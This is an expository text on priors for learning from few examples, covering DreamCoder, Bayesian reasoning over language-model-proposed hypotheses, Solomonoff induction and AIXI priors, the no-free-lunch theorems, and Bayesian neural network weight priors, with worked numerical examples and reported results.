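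The abstraction phase looks for the library that maximises

P(library) × Π Σ P(task | program) × P(program | library), summed over programs and multiplied over tasks

This makes the prior hierarchical, because the library that shapes each new program comes from earlier tasks. The exact sum covers infinitely many programs, but DreamCoder uses only the five or fewer it kept for each task, much as BPL uses five parses of an image.

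Dreaming is a form of amortised inference. Training the network takes many more examples than 200 tasks can provide, but the library can generate as many as necessary. Ellis and colleagues trained the network to predict the single best program for each task instead of the whole posterior. Many programs, such as x, x + 0 and x + 0 + 0, do the same thing, and spreading probability over them wastes search time. In a small test with addition, the network added zero 2.5% of the time after this training, compared with 31.9% when it learned the whole posterior.

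### One new routine

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in a longer account also called *DreamCoder*, show how the system discovers "map", a standard routine that applies an operation to every item in a list. It starts with operations for taking lists apart and putting them together, and finds a program for doubling every number in a list. In plainer notation, the program is

repeat: if(is-empty(list), empty, join(first(list) + first(list), again(rest(list))))

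The program returns an empty list if its input is empty. Otherwise it doubles the first number and attaches it to the result of doing the same to the rest of the list. A program that subtracts one from every number differs only in that it subtracts one instead of doubling.

The code that the two programs share surrounds the code that differs, so looking for repeated fragments would miss most of it. DreamCoder considers about 10^14 equivalent rewritings of the two programs in this example. It stores them in a graph with about a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute. One rewriting separates the shared pattern, map, from the operation inside it. The doubling program then becomes map(z → z + z).

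The table uses a simplified count to show the benefit of adding map to the library. It counts each use of an operation or variable as one symbol, except the z before the arrow, which only names the variable. It assumes that all symbols are equally probable, with 20 to choose from before map is added and 21 afterwards.

| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols needed to define map | – | 12 |
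| Symbols needed to double every number | 14 | 4 |
| Symbols needed to subtract one from every number | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |
| Prior probability of the doubling program | 1 in 1.6 × 10^18 | 1 in 190,000 |

The new routine makes the doubling program about eight trillion times more probable and shortens the search by a similar factor. With only the doubling task, adding map would have increased the total from 14 symbols to 16. The routine becomes worthwhile when a second task uses the same pattern. It also has a small drawback. Every choice now has 21 options instead of 20, so a ten-symbol program that doesn't use map becomes about 1.6 times less probable.

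New routines can use earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used that routine to find the largest number, and then to find the nth largest, which let it sort a list in five function calls. It found this solution in under ten minutes after six cycles. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting operations, and a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

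The library changes which programs are short, and therefore which are probable and which the system can find in time. It doesn't make any new programs possible, because every routine in it is a combination of the original operations.

### Results with and without each part

Ellis and colleagues tested versions of DreamCoder without library learning or without the network. The difference is visible when the system infers a pattern from five strings ($5.70, $3.40, $2.80, $5.40 and $3.70) and generates more strings like them.

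| Version | New strings |
|---|---|
| Full system | $2.40, $3.30 |
| No library learning | $5=50, $7#40 |
| No network | $.0, $873.30 |

The full system solved nearly 100% of new problems in drawing pictures with a simulated pen and in stacking toy blocks, while neither reduced version solved more than 60%. In each of the six main subjects, the full system solved at least as many problems as the best alternative.

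DreamCoder's results on text-editing problems show the effect of experience. A typical problem gives the example "Alan Turing" → "A.T." and requires a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems within ten minutes each. After practising on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's limit of an hour on eight processors, it solved 84.3%. The best program in the competition, which had a hand-designed library for each problem, solved 82.4%.

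Two further experiments started from more general operations. In one, DreamCoder learned routines for vector algebra from numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and used them to express laws such as Newton's law of gravitation. Its best run solved 93.3% of the tasks. Its average was 84.3%, only slightly above the 81.1% average of an earlier system with a simpler way of building libraries. In the other experiment, DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and built standard routines such as map and fold, which combines the items of a list into one result.

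Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, but the 20 programming tasks took five days on 64, or nearly a year of processor time. Learning a vocabulary therefore takes a lot of computation at first, but it reduces the computation needed for each later task.

### What people still supplied

DreamCoder learns a separate library for each subject, and in each case people chose the starting operations.

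| Subject | Operations supplied at the start |
|---|---|
| Lists | Map, fold, length, conditionals, arithmetic, and tests for square and prime numbers |
| Text editing | General list operations, characters and strings |
| Drawing | Pen movements, loops, saving and restoring the pen's state, arithmetic on angles and distances |
| Block towers | Loops and movements of a simulated hand |
| Text patterns | The building blocks of regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text |
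| Curve fitting | Addition, multiplication, division and adjustable numbers |
| Physical laws | Map, fold and arithmetic |
| Introductory programming | Conditionals, comparison, addition, subtraction, list construction and recursion |

People also chose the tasks. Short programs had to be able to solve some of them, since the system can't extract useful pieces until it has solved something, and these easy tasks had to require the same routines as the hard ones. Ellis and colleagues warn that mixing easy list problems with hard graph problems would not work, because routines learned from lists would be of little use on graphs. They also designed the neural networks for each kind of input, such as a convolutional network for pictures.

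DreamCoder automates an important part of the designer's work, but someone still has to know enough about a subject to choose a starting language and a graded set of exercises. In 2020, Ellis and colleagues suggested starting from richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages, rather than learning everything from a minimal language.

### Hypotheses in words

Language models offer another source of vocabulary. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, let hypotheses be any description in English. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64 in the number game, the procedure is as follows:

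1. Show the examples to a language model and sample up to 100 descriptions of the rule, such as "a power of two" or "even".
2. Remove duplicates and have a language model translate each description into a short Python program.
3. Run the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 to see which ones it accepts, and compute the likelihood of the examples. The size principle applies as before, with a small allowance for errors.
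4. Apply Bayes' rule as if the proposed descriptions were the whole hypothesis space.

Ellis compared two priors. One is the probability that a small pretrained language model assigns to the description. The other converts the description into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and combines them with weights fitted to people's judgments.

Ellis describes the pretrained prior's fit to number-game data from Tenenbaum's eight participants as decent and the tuned prior's fit as very close. Both needed only 50 to 100 proposals, compared with the 5,083 hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model. Writing hypotheses in Python instead of English made the fit significantly worse, even with tuning. Proposing rules without looking at the examples rarely produced a relevant rule and also made the fit significantly worse.

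A larger test used 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object", which 1,596 people learned from successive batches of coloured shapes. The tuned model explained 81% of the variation in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. Tuning was critical here because the same concept can be worded in many ways, and the pretrained prior was too sensitive to the wording.

The 81% comes from new sequences of examples and different participants, but the concepts are the same ones Ellis used for tuning. A stricter test used two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". People learned both quickly. The model learned the majority concept after two batches and the least common concept after four, compared with three for people. A rival program-learning model had fitted the original data almost as well, using around a billion search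 steps, but its 28 operations had been chosen for the original concepts and could not express either new one.

English provides a much wider vocabulary than any of these hand-designed languages, but Ellis still designed the prompts and the likelihood for each experiment. The method also handles only concepts that people can put into words, not ones such as "dog" that depend on perception.

### Learning rules and worlds from a few observations

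Later systems apply the same idea to more complex hypotheses. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, each hypothesis has an English description and a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood measures how well the program's output matches the examples. The system keeps a small set of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, it uses a language model to revise them using all the examples so far, then recomputes their posteriors.

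In a test on 250 rules for transforming lists, the system used five proposals and predicted which rules people would find easy or hard far better than an earlier model that searched through up to 500,000 programs in a specially designed language. In a game where players work out a hidden rule by building arrangements of shapes, the system's fit to people's answers improved with more computation at first, then worsened. This makes sense for a model of people, who probably consider only a few hypotheses, but it means that a good fit is not evidence of accurate Bayesian inference.

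A hypothesis can also describe how an environment behaves. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a model that represents possible rules of a video game as programs and learns from playing the game and from verbal advice. Simulations show how well a set of rules explains what happened in play, and a language model estimates the probability that someone who believed those rules would give that advice.

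Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used language models to write programs for predicting what happens next in the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of one large program, they combined hundreds of small ones, each covering a single rule such as "if a player touches a skull, then the player dies". The combined prediction is

P(next state | history) ∝ Π P_i(next state | history)^θ_i, multiplied over the small programs i

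The weight θ_i sets how much influence program i has. A program that doesn't apply to a situation gives every outcome equal probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

Splitting up the problem makes it easier for a language model to propose something correct. Suppose a game has ten rules and the model gets each right half the time. A complete program has only about one chance in a thousand of being entirely right, but two or three attempts at each rule will usually produce a correct version.

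The system learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 100 points by collecting a key and did so again in a rearranged version of the game. A standard reinforcement-learning method scored nothing even after 20 million steps, and a system that wrote a single large program also scored nothing. In Pong, the new system lost by an average of 12 points, which was better than the other methods did with little training. After 20 million steps, the reinforcement-learning method won by 17.

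These results depend on an object detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. Their method takes its representation from a language model, but it is not fully Bayesian because it chooses the weights by maximum likelihood instead of computing a posterior.

### What happens if the true hypothesis never comes up

Bayes' rule can compare only the hypotheses it is given. Suppose that, given the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, a language model generates only "even numbers" and "numbers below 70". With equal priors, their posteriors are 0.78 and 0.22. "Powers of two" would have been about 4,800 times as probable as "even numbers", but the model didn't generate it. As in other cases of misspecification, the posteriors don't reveal the omission.

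This supports the objection that success depends entirely on the language model and the Bayesian scoring is irrelevant. The problem is worse when the model rarely proposes the right answer. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 independent proposals all miss it 37% of the time, and if the chance is 0.01%, they all miss it 99% of the time. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) likewise concludes that the bottleneck in this kind of search is proposing good programs, not checking them.

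Ellis found that a weaker language model could nearly match a stronger one on the number game if it made more proposals, which suggests that it sometimes proposed the right rules. *HypoSpace* (2025) reports a less encouraging result on problems where researchers can list every valid explanation, such as the causal diagrams that fit a set of interventions. The leading models of the time gave valid answers but repeated a few and missed many others. Taking more samples is an inefficient way to find valid hypotheses to which a model gives almost no probability.

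The most direct evidence comes from *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), in which language models both proposed Python programs and supplied their prior probabilities. The system had to identify 1,114 hidden functions, starting with one or ten examples. It could then choose further inputs and see the results, up to 30 examples in total. The table shows the range of accuracy across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

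| Method | Starting with one example | Starting with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, choosing its own inputs | 6–25% | 11–30% |
| With Bayesian scoring and choice of inputs | 17–33% | 18–42% |

Bayesian scoring helped five of the six models, by up to 22 percentage points, but even the best combination failed on more than half of the functions. Chan and Cotterell attribute much of the remaining gap to the models' limited ability to write code that fits the examples.

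The rest of the failures show that proposing the true program is not always enough. The system groups programs that behave identically on a set of test inputs, and stops when one group has more than half the probability. If a wrong group starts with 60%, the system stops without asking for more examples. Chan and Cotterell prove that it returns a wrong answer exactly when some group with a higher prior than the true one fits all the answers received. For every model they tested, the most probable group was right far less often than its prior probability implied. This overconfidence may be smaller in the strongest models of 2026, which are much larger.

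One remedy is to revise the hypotheses as evidence arrives. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), a system begins with a misleading rule about which keys open which boxes. On every trial, a language model rewrites the hypothesis that fits worst. This gives the system repeated chances to find the true rule, though the language model still has to be able to generate it.

*BRAPO* (2026), which describes a method for improving programs through experiments, instead reserves some probability for hypotheses that the language model has not yet stated. This reserve spreads its predictions over a wider range of outcomes than the stated hypotheses do. Suppose the reserve has 10% of the probability, and an experiment produces a result that had a 10% chance under the reserve and a 0.1% chance under the stated hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the reserve's share rises to 92%. The stated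 hypotheses are then probably all wrong, but someone still has to propose a better one.

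## A universal prior for every computable problem

DreamCoder builds its library from experience, but people still had to choose its starting operations for each subject. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would avoid this work. It covers every process a computer program can carry out and gives shorter programs more probability. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues write in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) that the resulting method arguably solved the problem of induction. Its guarantees are excellent over long sequences of data but very weak for a single example, and no computer can run the method exactly.

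### Weighting programs by their length

Solomonoff induction treats data as a string of symbols, usually 0s and 1s, and predicts the next symbol from the ones so far. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability that the data begin with a string x is

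M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the probability that the symbol *a* follows the data so far, *x*, as *M*(*xa*) / *M*(*x*). This is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all the programs that agree with *x*.

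The table works through a case with only three programs, whose lengths are invented. The true process repeats 01.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Posterior after 0 | Posterior after 01 | Posterior after 0101010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 | 1/256 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 01 forever | 9 | 1/512 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 13 | 1/8,192 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |

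After one symbol, the learner expects another 0 with probability 0.65, because the shortest program prints another 0. The second symbol eliminates that program and leaves the correct program with 94% of the probability. The full sum contains infinitely many programs, including at least one for every computable process. The true process can therefore be missing from the hypothesis space, as "contains the digit 6" was in the number game, only if no program can generate it.

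### A bound on the total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the truth. Let μ be the true process and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that generates it. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for each possible symbol and the true probability, square the differences and add them up. The theorem states that

expected squared error, summed over all steps ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

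where ln 2 is about 0.69. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of symbols, so over an endless sequence the error must shrink towards zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) stresses how little the theorem assumes, since it holds for every computable source.

In the simplest case, the process has no randomness and the learner always guesses the more probable symbol. Each wrong guess then eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight, because they made the same wrong prediction. The remaining weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^−K, because the true program is never eliminated. It can therefore halve at most K times, so the learner makes at most K errors.

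A limit on the total error does not limit the error of the first prediction, which is the one that matters in one-shot learning. If the shortest program has 100 bits, the bound is 69. A single prediction has a squared error of at most 2, so the bound would allow the first 34 predictions to be as wrong as possible. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* says the theorem justifies using the method on "long sequences of low complexity". *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) concludes that the method works once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

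A single example can be a long sequence. An Omniglot image has 11,025 pixels, and a learner that predicted them one at a time might discover well before the last pixel that ink forms continuous lines. But one-shot learning requires the learner to tell which other images show the same character, and it makes its first such prediction only after seeing the whole image. The pixels of one drawing contain no direct evidence of how much drawings of that character vary.

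### Why no computer can run it

The hardness results for belief networks concerned sums that take too long to finish, but Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so no algorithm can calculate it exactly in any amount of time. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output matches the data. Its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how far below that value it remains. A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they improve.

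In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains a more general obstacle, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. Every predictor that a computer can run fails to learn some computable sequence. To construct one, we run the predictor at each step and choose as the next symbol one to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

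Limiting the running time makes the idea usable, but the search time grows exponentially with program length. Leonid Levin's 1973 search method applies when a computer can check whether a program's answer is correct. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^−ℓ share of the time, so if an ℓ-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search finds a solution within about 2^ℓ × t steps. DreamCoder's search time grows in the same way, but its library shortens the programs it needs.

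In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In a simple version, a program's weight is 2^−ℓ divided by the number of steps it needs to print the data, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. Programs that need more than T steps have a total weight of at most 1/T, so a computer can ignore them with a known margin of error. A weaker form of the bound on errors also holds. If the true program has K bits and takes n² steps to print n symbols, its weight after 1,000 symbols is 2^−K divided by a million, so the learner makes at most K + 20 errors on those symbols.

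Even so, the calculation is very long. A particular string of 100 symbols may have a probability of about 2^−100, and estimating it this way would require running programs for more than 2^100 steps. The speed prior also gives little weight to processes that are simple but slow. Putnam's argument still applies too. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than a rival that takes about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite.

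### Short on which machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that on another machine "repeat 01 forever" takes 7 bits and "print 0 forever" takes 10, while the third program in the table still takes 13. After a single 0, the posterior for "repeat 01 forever" is 0.88 instead of 0.33, and the probability of another 0 is 0.11 instead of 0.65.

Such differences between any two machines are limited. A universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates them. If the interpreter is c bits long, every program becomes at most c bits longer, so no string's probability falls by more than a factor of 2^c. The bound on the number of errors rises by at most c.

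Over a million symbols, 20 more errors hardly matter. But when learning from a single example, an interpreter of 20 bits matters more, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about a million. In the number game, each number that fitted both "powers of two" and "even numbers" changed the odds by a factor of 8.3, so it would take seven such numbers to overcome a millionfold difference.

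The interpreter can also be as long as we like. Sterkenburg notes that, for any given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two universal priors "can be literally anything". We can see this by adapting a construction from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). We take an ordinary machine and require every program to begin with m extra bits. The new machine runs the rest of the program as before, but flips the i-th output symbol if the i-th extra bit is 1. The prior treats the extra bits as coin tosses, so it treats the first m output symbols as coin tosses too.

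A learner with this prior gives both symbols an equal chance at each of the first m steps, whatever it has seen, and m could be a million. During those steps it can generalise no better than the learner that treated every subset of numbers alike. Yet the prior is still universal, and the convergence theorem still holds with about m added to the length of the shortest program.

### When the learner also acts

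Leike and Hutter designed their constructions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI applies a universal prior to environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In their "indifference prior", the extra bits scramble the agent's actions instead of the output symbols. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, its actions don't change what it expects to happen during that time, so all actions look equally good to it.

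Their "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow any rule of behaviour that a program can carry out:

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it.
2. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture a much smaller weight, ε/2.
3. Let the agent choose its actions by expected reward, with all rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

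While the agent obeys the rule, both environments predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment has a probability of 99%, and the expected reward for breaking the rule is below 0.01. The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly, and by following the rule it predicts only every third symbol correctly. It would still follow the rule and earn 1/3 on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

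This result applies to agents that plan ahead and learn only from the results of the actions they take. A system that only predicts sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so with enough data it recovers from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it considers only the next reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that adding exploration, in which the agent tries actions it would not otherwise choose, can reduce the problem.

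Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude such machines. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

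### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that, without assumptions about the problem, no learning method is better on average than any other on inputs outside the training set. In its simplest form, there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the labels contain no noise. Averaged uniformly over all k^n functions from inputs to labels, every learning algorithm has an expected accuracy of 1/k on the inputs it was not trained on.

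Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by counting, and give an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Of the 19^16 functions that fit these observations, exactly 19^15 give each possible value of f(0), so under the uniform average each guess is right one time in 19. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19 also fits and gives f(0) = 9.

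They show that the theorem still applies when a learner can draw on earlier tasks. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, knowing the first hundred functions completely doesn't help predict the next. A hierarchical prior can therefore learn from related tasks only if its top level already gives higher probability to tasks that resemble one another.

The uniform average is a very unfavourable assumption, because almost all of the functions have no pattern and there are too few short programs to describe them. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems are not typical of this average because they share a great deal of structure. A preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that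 have simple descriptions. A single learning method with this preference could then work in many domains, even though it would fail on most of the functions in Wolpert's average.

This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem rules out general-purpose learning, but it doesn't settle which prior to use, because there are many measures of simplicity. In the example with 19 inputs, f(x) = x belongs to the 361 straight lines, while the rival function belongs to the 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². The families are the same size, so a preference for small families doesn't favour either function. A preference for polynomials of low degree does favour f(x) = x, but it would do badly on "round x down to the nearest ten", which is a short program but a complicated polynomial.

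We can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity, because we can devise a code that gives a hypothesis with probability p a description of about log2(1/p) bits. The most probable hypotheses then have the shortest descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask what complexity should be measured relative to. They add that appealing to past success doesn't answer this question, because doing so assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones.

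Their own proposal is to measure program length on a machine that already has access to everything the learner knows, including other programming languages, stored data and trained models. They prove that another predictor can substantially outperform this version of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains information about the new data that the learner's background lacks. Under this proposal, BPL's knowledge of 30 alphabets would be part of the machine, so a program for a new letter could be short. But the guarantee still concerns total error, doesn't account for computing time and includes a constant that depends on the machine. It is also only a guarantee that no accessible method would do much better, not that the predictions will be good.

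Sterkenburg is more sceptical. He argues that the convergence theorem depends on giving every computable process some weight, and that the preference for short programs does not help explain the convergence. A computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, so advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. His objection is persuasive for learning from one example, because the differences between universal priors matter most when there are few data, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

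Researchers have also looked for measures of simplicity that are easier to compute than program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that choosing a neural network with small weights is equivalent to choosing a short program. The proof holds only in the limit of infinitely complex tasks, and learning a concept from a single example is far from that limit.

### Networks trained on random programs

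Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff's prior by training neural networks on the output of random programs, an instance of the common method of training networks on samples from a prior. They used a language with seven instructions in which every string is a valid program, and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. The networks learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it. With unlimited data and a network able to represent the answer, training would converge to a version of the prior with the same limits on time and length.

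Larger networks made better predictions. All of them beat an estimate of what the ideal method would achieve, but the estimate was too rough to show that they came close to the ideal. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as reversing strings. In separate experiments on other artificial data, transformers did poorly on sequences four times as long as those in training.

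Choosing how to generate random programs is also a choice of prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that changing the probabilities of the instructions produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that, under mild conditions, such changes keep the prior universal, but acknowledged that their machine does not necessarily favour tasks people care about. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly objects that the structure in the networks' predictions comes from the process that generates the programs.

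Later work has changed that process. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) passes random noise through one random program after another, and shows that under controlled conditions each pass brings the data closer to the universal distribution. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a second network to write the programs. It earns a reward for programs whose output would push the predicting network further in the direction in which it has recently been learning. They compared three sources of training data, none of which included natural text, images or sound:

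| Source of training data | Prediction of natural data | Learning from examples in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with shorter ones more probable | Improved slowly with more computation | Little sign of it |
| Hand-designed random grammars | Best on text and code | Good at recalling paired items, weak on most other tasks |
| Programs written by the second network | Best on images, music, audio and speech | Improved with more examples on all six tasks |

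The programs from the fixed prior were mostly uninteresting. In a sample of 164 million, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones, all of which appeared during the second network's training. A universal prior gives programs for these missing sequences some probability, but evidently too little for a network to learn much from them.

The network trained on the second network's programs could reverse strings with almost perfect accuracy after enough examples. On an addition task, it began to get the lower digits of the binary sums right after about four examples and the higher digits after about eight. This is few-shot learning without any natural training data. However, all the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't clear how larger ones would compare.

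Even a well-trained approximation can be poor on unusual tasks. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network whose total prediction loss, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, is within η bits of the ideal. They prove that its extra squared error, summed over the whole sequence, is of order η on average but can be of order η/w on a task with prior probability w. If η is 0.001 and the task's shortest program has 30 bits, η/w is about a million. The error can be this large because predicting badly after an opening that almost never occurs in training hardly affects the network's average loss. If a task always starts with that opening, every later prediction may be affected.

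Li and Teng also bound the error from prior shift. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη. With C = 100 and η = 0.001, this is about 7, nearly all of it from the logarithm. A moderate shift therefore does limited harm over a long sequence. But the bound is again on the total error over the sequence, and a total of 7 is enough to make the first few predictions useless.

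## Bayesian neural networks and priors placed on weights

Programs are hard to search because changing one symbol can change everything a program does. Neural networks are easier to search. A network's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a small change to one weight usually changes the output only slightly. In a Bayesian neural network, each setting of all the weights is a hypothesis, so the modeler has to choose a prior over a space that can have millions of dimensions.

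The usual choice is an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) prior on each weight, centred on zero and often with the same variance for all weights. It is used mainly for convenience. When the variance is shared, one number describes the whole prior, and the MAP estimate is what engineers already get from ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, warn that model details that seem irrelevant can greatly affect the posterior, particularly in high dimensions. Yet Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, report that there is no widely accepted way to choose a better prior.

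### From weights to functions

People have beliefs about functions, such as which photographs should get the same label, but it is hard to tell what a prior on weights implies about the function a network computes. Suppose a network has ten layers with one weight each, so that its output is the input multiplied by all ten weights. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1, so does their product. Yet about half of all random draws give a product smaller than 0.002 in size, and a few give a very large one. A prior that is mild for each weight therefore implies that the network probably almost ignores its input. For deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the prior on the output is a mixture of bell curves of different widths.

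The prior can also assign different densities to weights that compute the same function. If one weight leads into a ReLU unit and another leads out of it, the weights 1 and 1 compute the same function as 2 and 1/2. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight gives the first pair about three times the density of the second.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew random weights from the prior for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and ran the resulting networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph. Averaging over many networks hid this, because different networks favoured different classes. If a learner with this prior saw one photograph labelled "frog", it would shift its probability towards networks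 that classify nearly every photograph as a frog.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) defend the Gaussian prior, arguing that the prior over functions depends more on the network's architecture (how its units are connected) than on the distribution of its weights. When they tried three weight priors on a network that classifies film reviews, its accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. But that network learned from thousands of reviews, far more examples than a one-shot learner has.

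### One example and many weights

Linear regression shows how little one example can determine. The prediction is w · x = w1x1 + … + wdxd, with d weights and d input numbers. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ², and the noise has variance s². After one example with input x and output y, the posterior is also Gaussian:

- mean = σ² × y × x / (σ²|x|² + s²)
- variance in the direction of x = σ²s² / (σ²|x|² + s²)
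- variance in each direction at right angles to x = σ²

Suppose there are two weights with σ = 1, the training example has input (1, 1) and output 2, and the noise is negligible. The example fixes w1 + w2 at 2 but gives no information about w1 − w2. The prediction for the input (2, 2) is therefore 4, with negligible uncertainty. The prediction for (1, −1) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4, the same as before the example.

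With d weights, one example constrains one direction and leaves the prior unchanged in the other d − 1. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so one image leaves 783 directions unconstrained. For a new image at 60 degrees to the first, three quarters of the prior variance in the prediction remains. This learner generalises only by assuming that inputs at a small angle to each other have similar outputs, but moving a thin pen stroke a few pixels can make the angle large.

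Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, point out that when the training data do not constrain some weights of a linear model, the positive and negative values of those weights cancel, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. In a network with ReLU units they do not cancel, so the unconstrained weights can distort the average prediction.

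### Dead pixels

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the network receives them as zeros. A weight attached to one of these "dead pixels" is always multiplied by zero during training, so its value has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. The MAP estimate sets the weight to the peak of the prior, which is zero.

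Suppose that noise in a test image gives the dead pixel a value of 3. A ReLU unit receives 1 from the rest of the image and, for simplicity, its weight on the dead pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The unit's total input is then 4 or −2, so its output is 4 or 0, which averages 2. The MAP network gives the pixel zero weight and outputs 1. Averaging over the posterior therefore doubles the unit's output, even though the training data provided no information about the pixel's weight.

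Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any linear relationship that holds throughout the training data. For example, if two pixels are always equal, the difference between their weights keeps its prior distribution. In their experiments, a Bayesian network with a commonly used prior did no better than guessing on digits that they had brightened or covered in artificial fog. Averaging the predictions of ten ordinary networks, trained separately, gave an accuracy above 90%.

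A small training set causes the same problem even without corruption, because 50 images can constrain at most 50 of the 784 directions. The table shows accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits.

| Training images | MAP estimate | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

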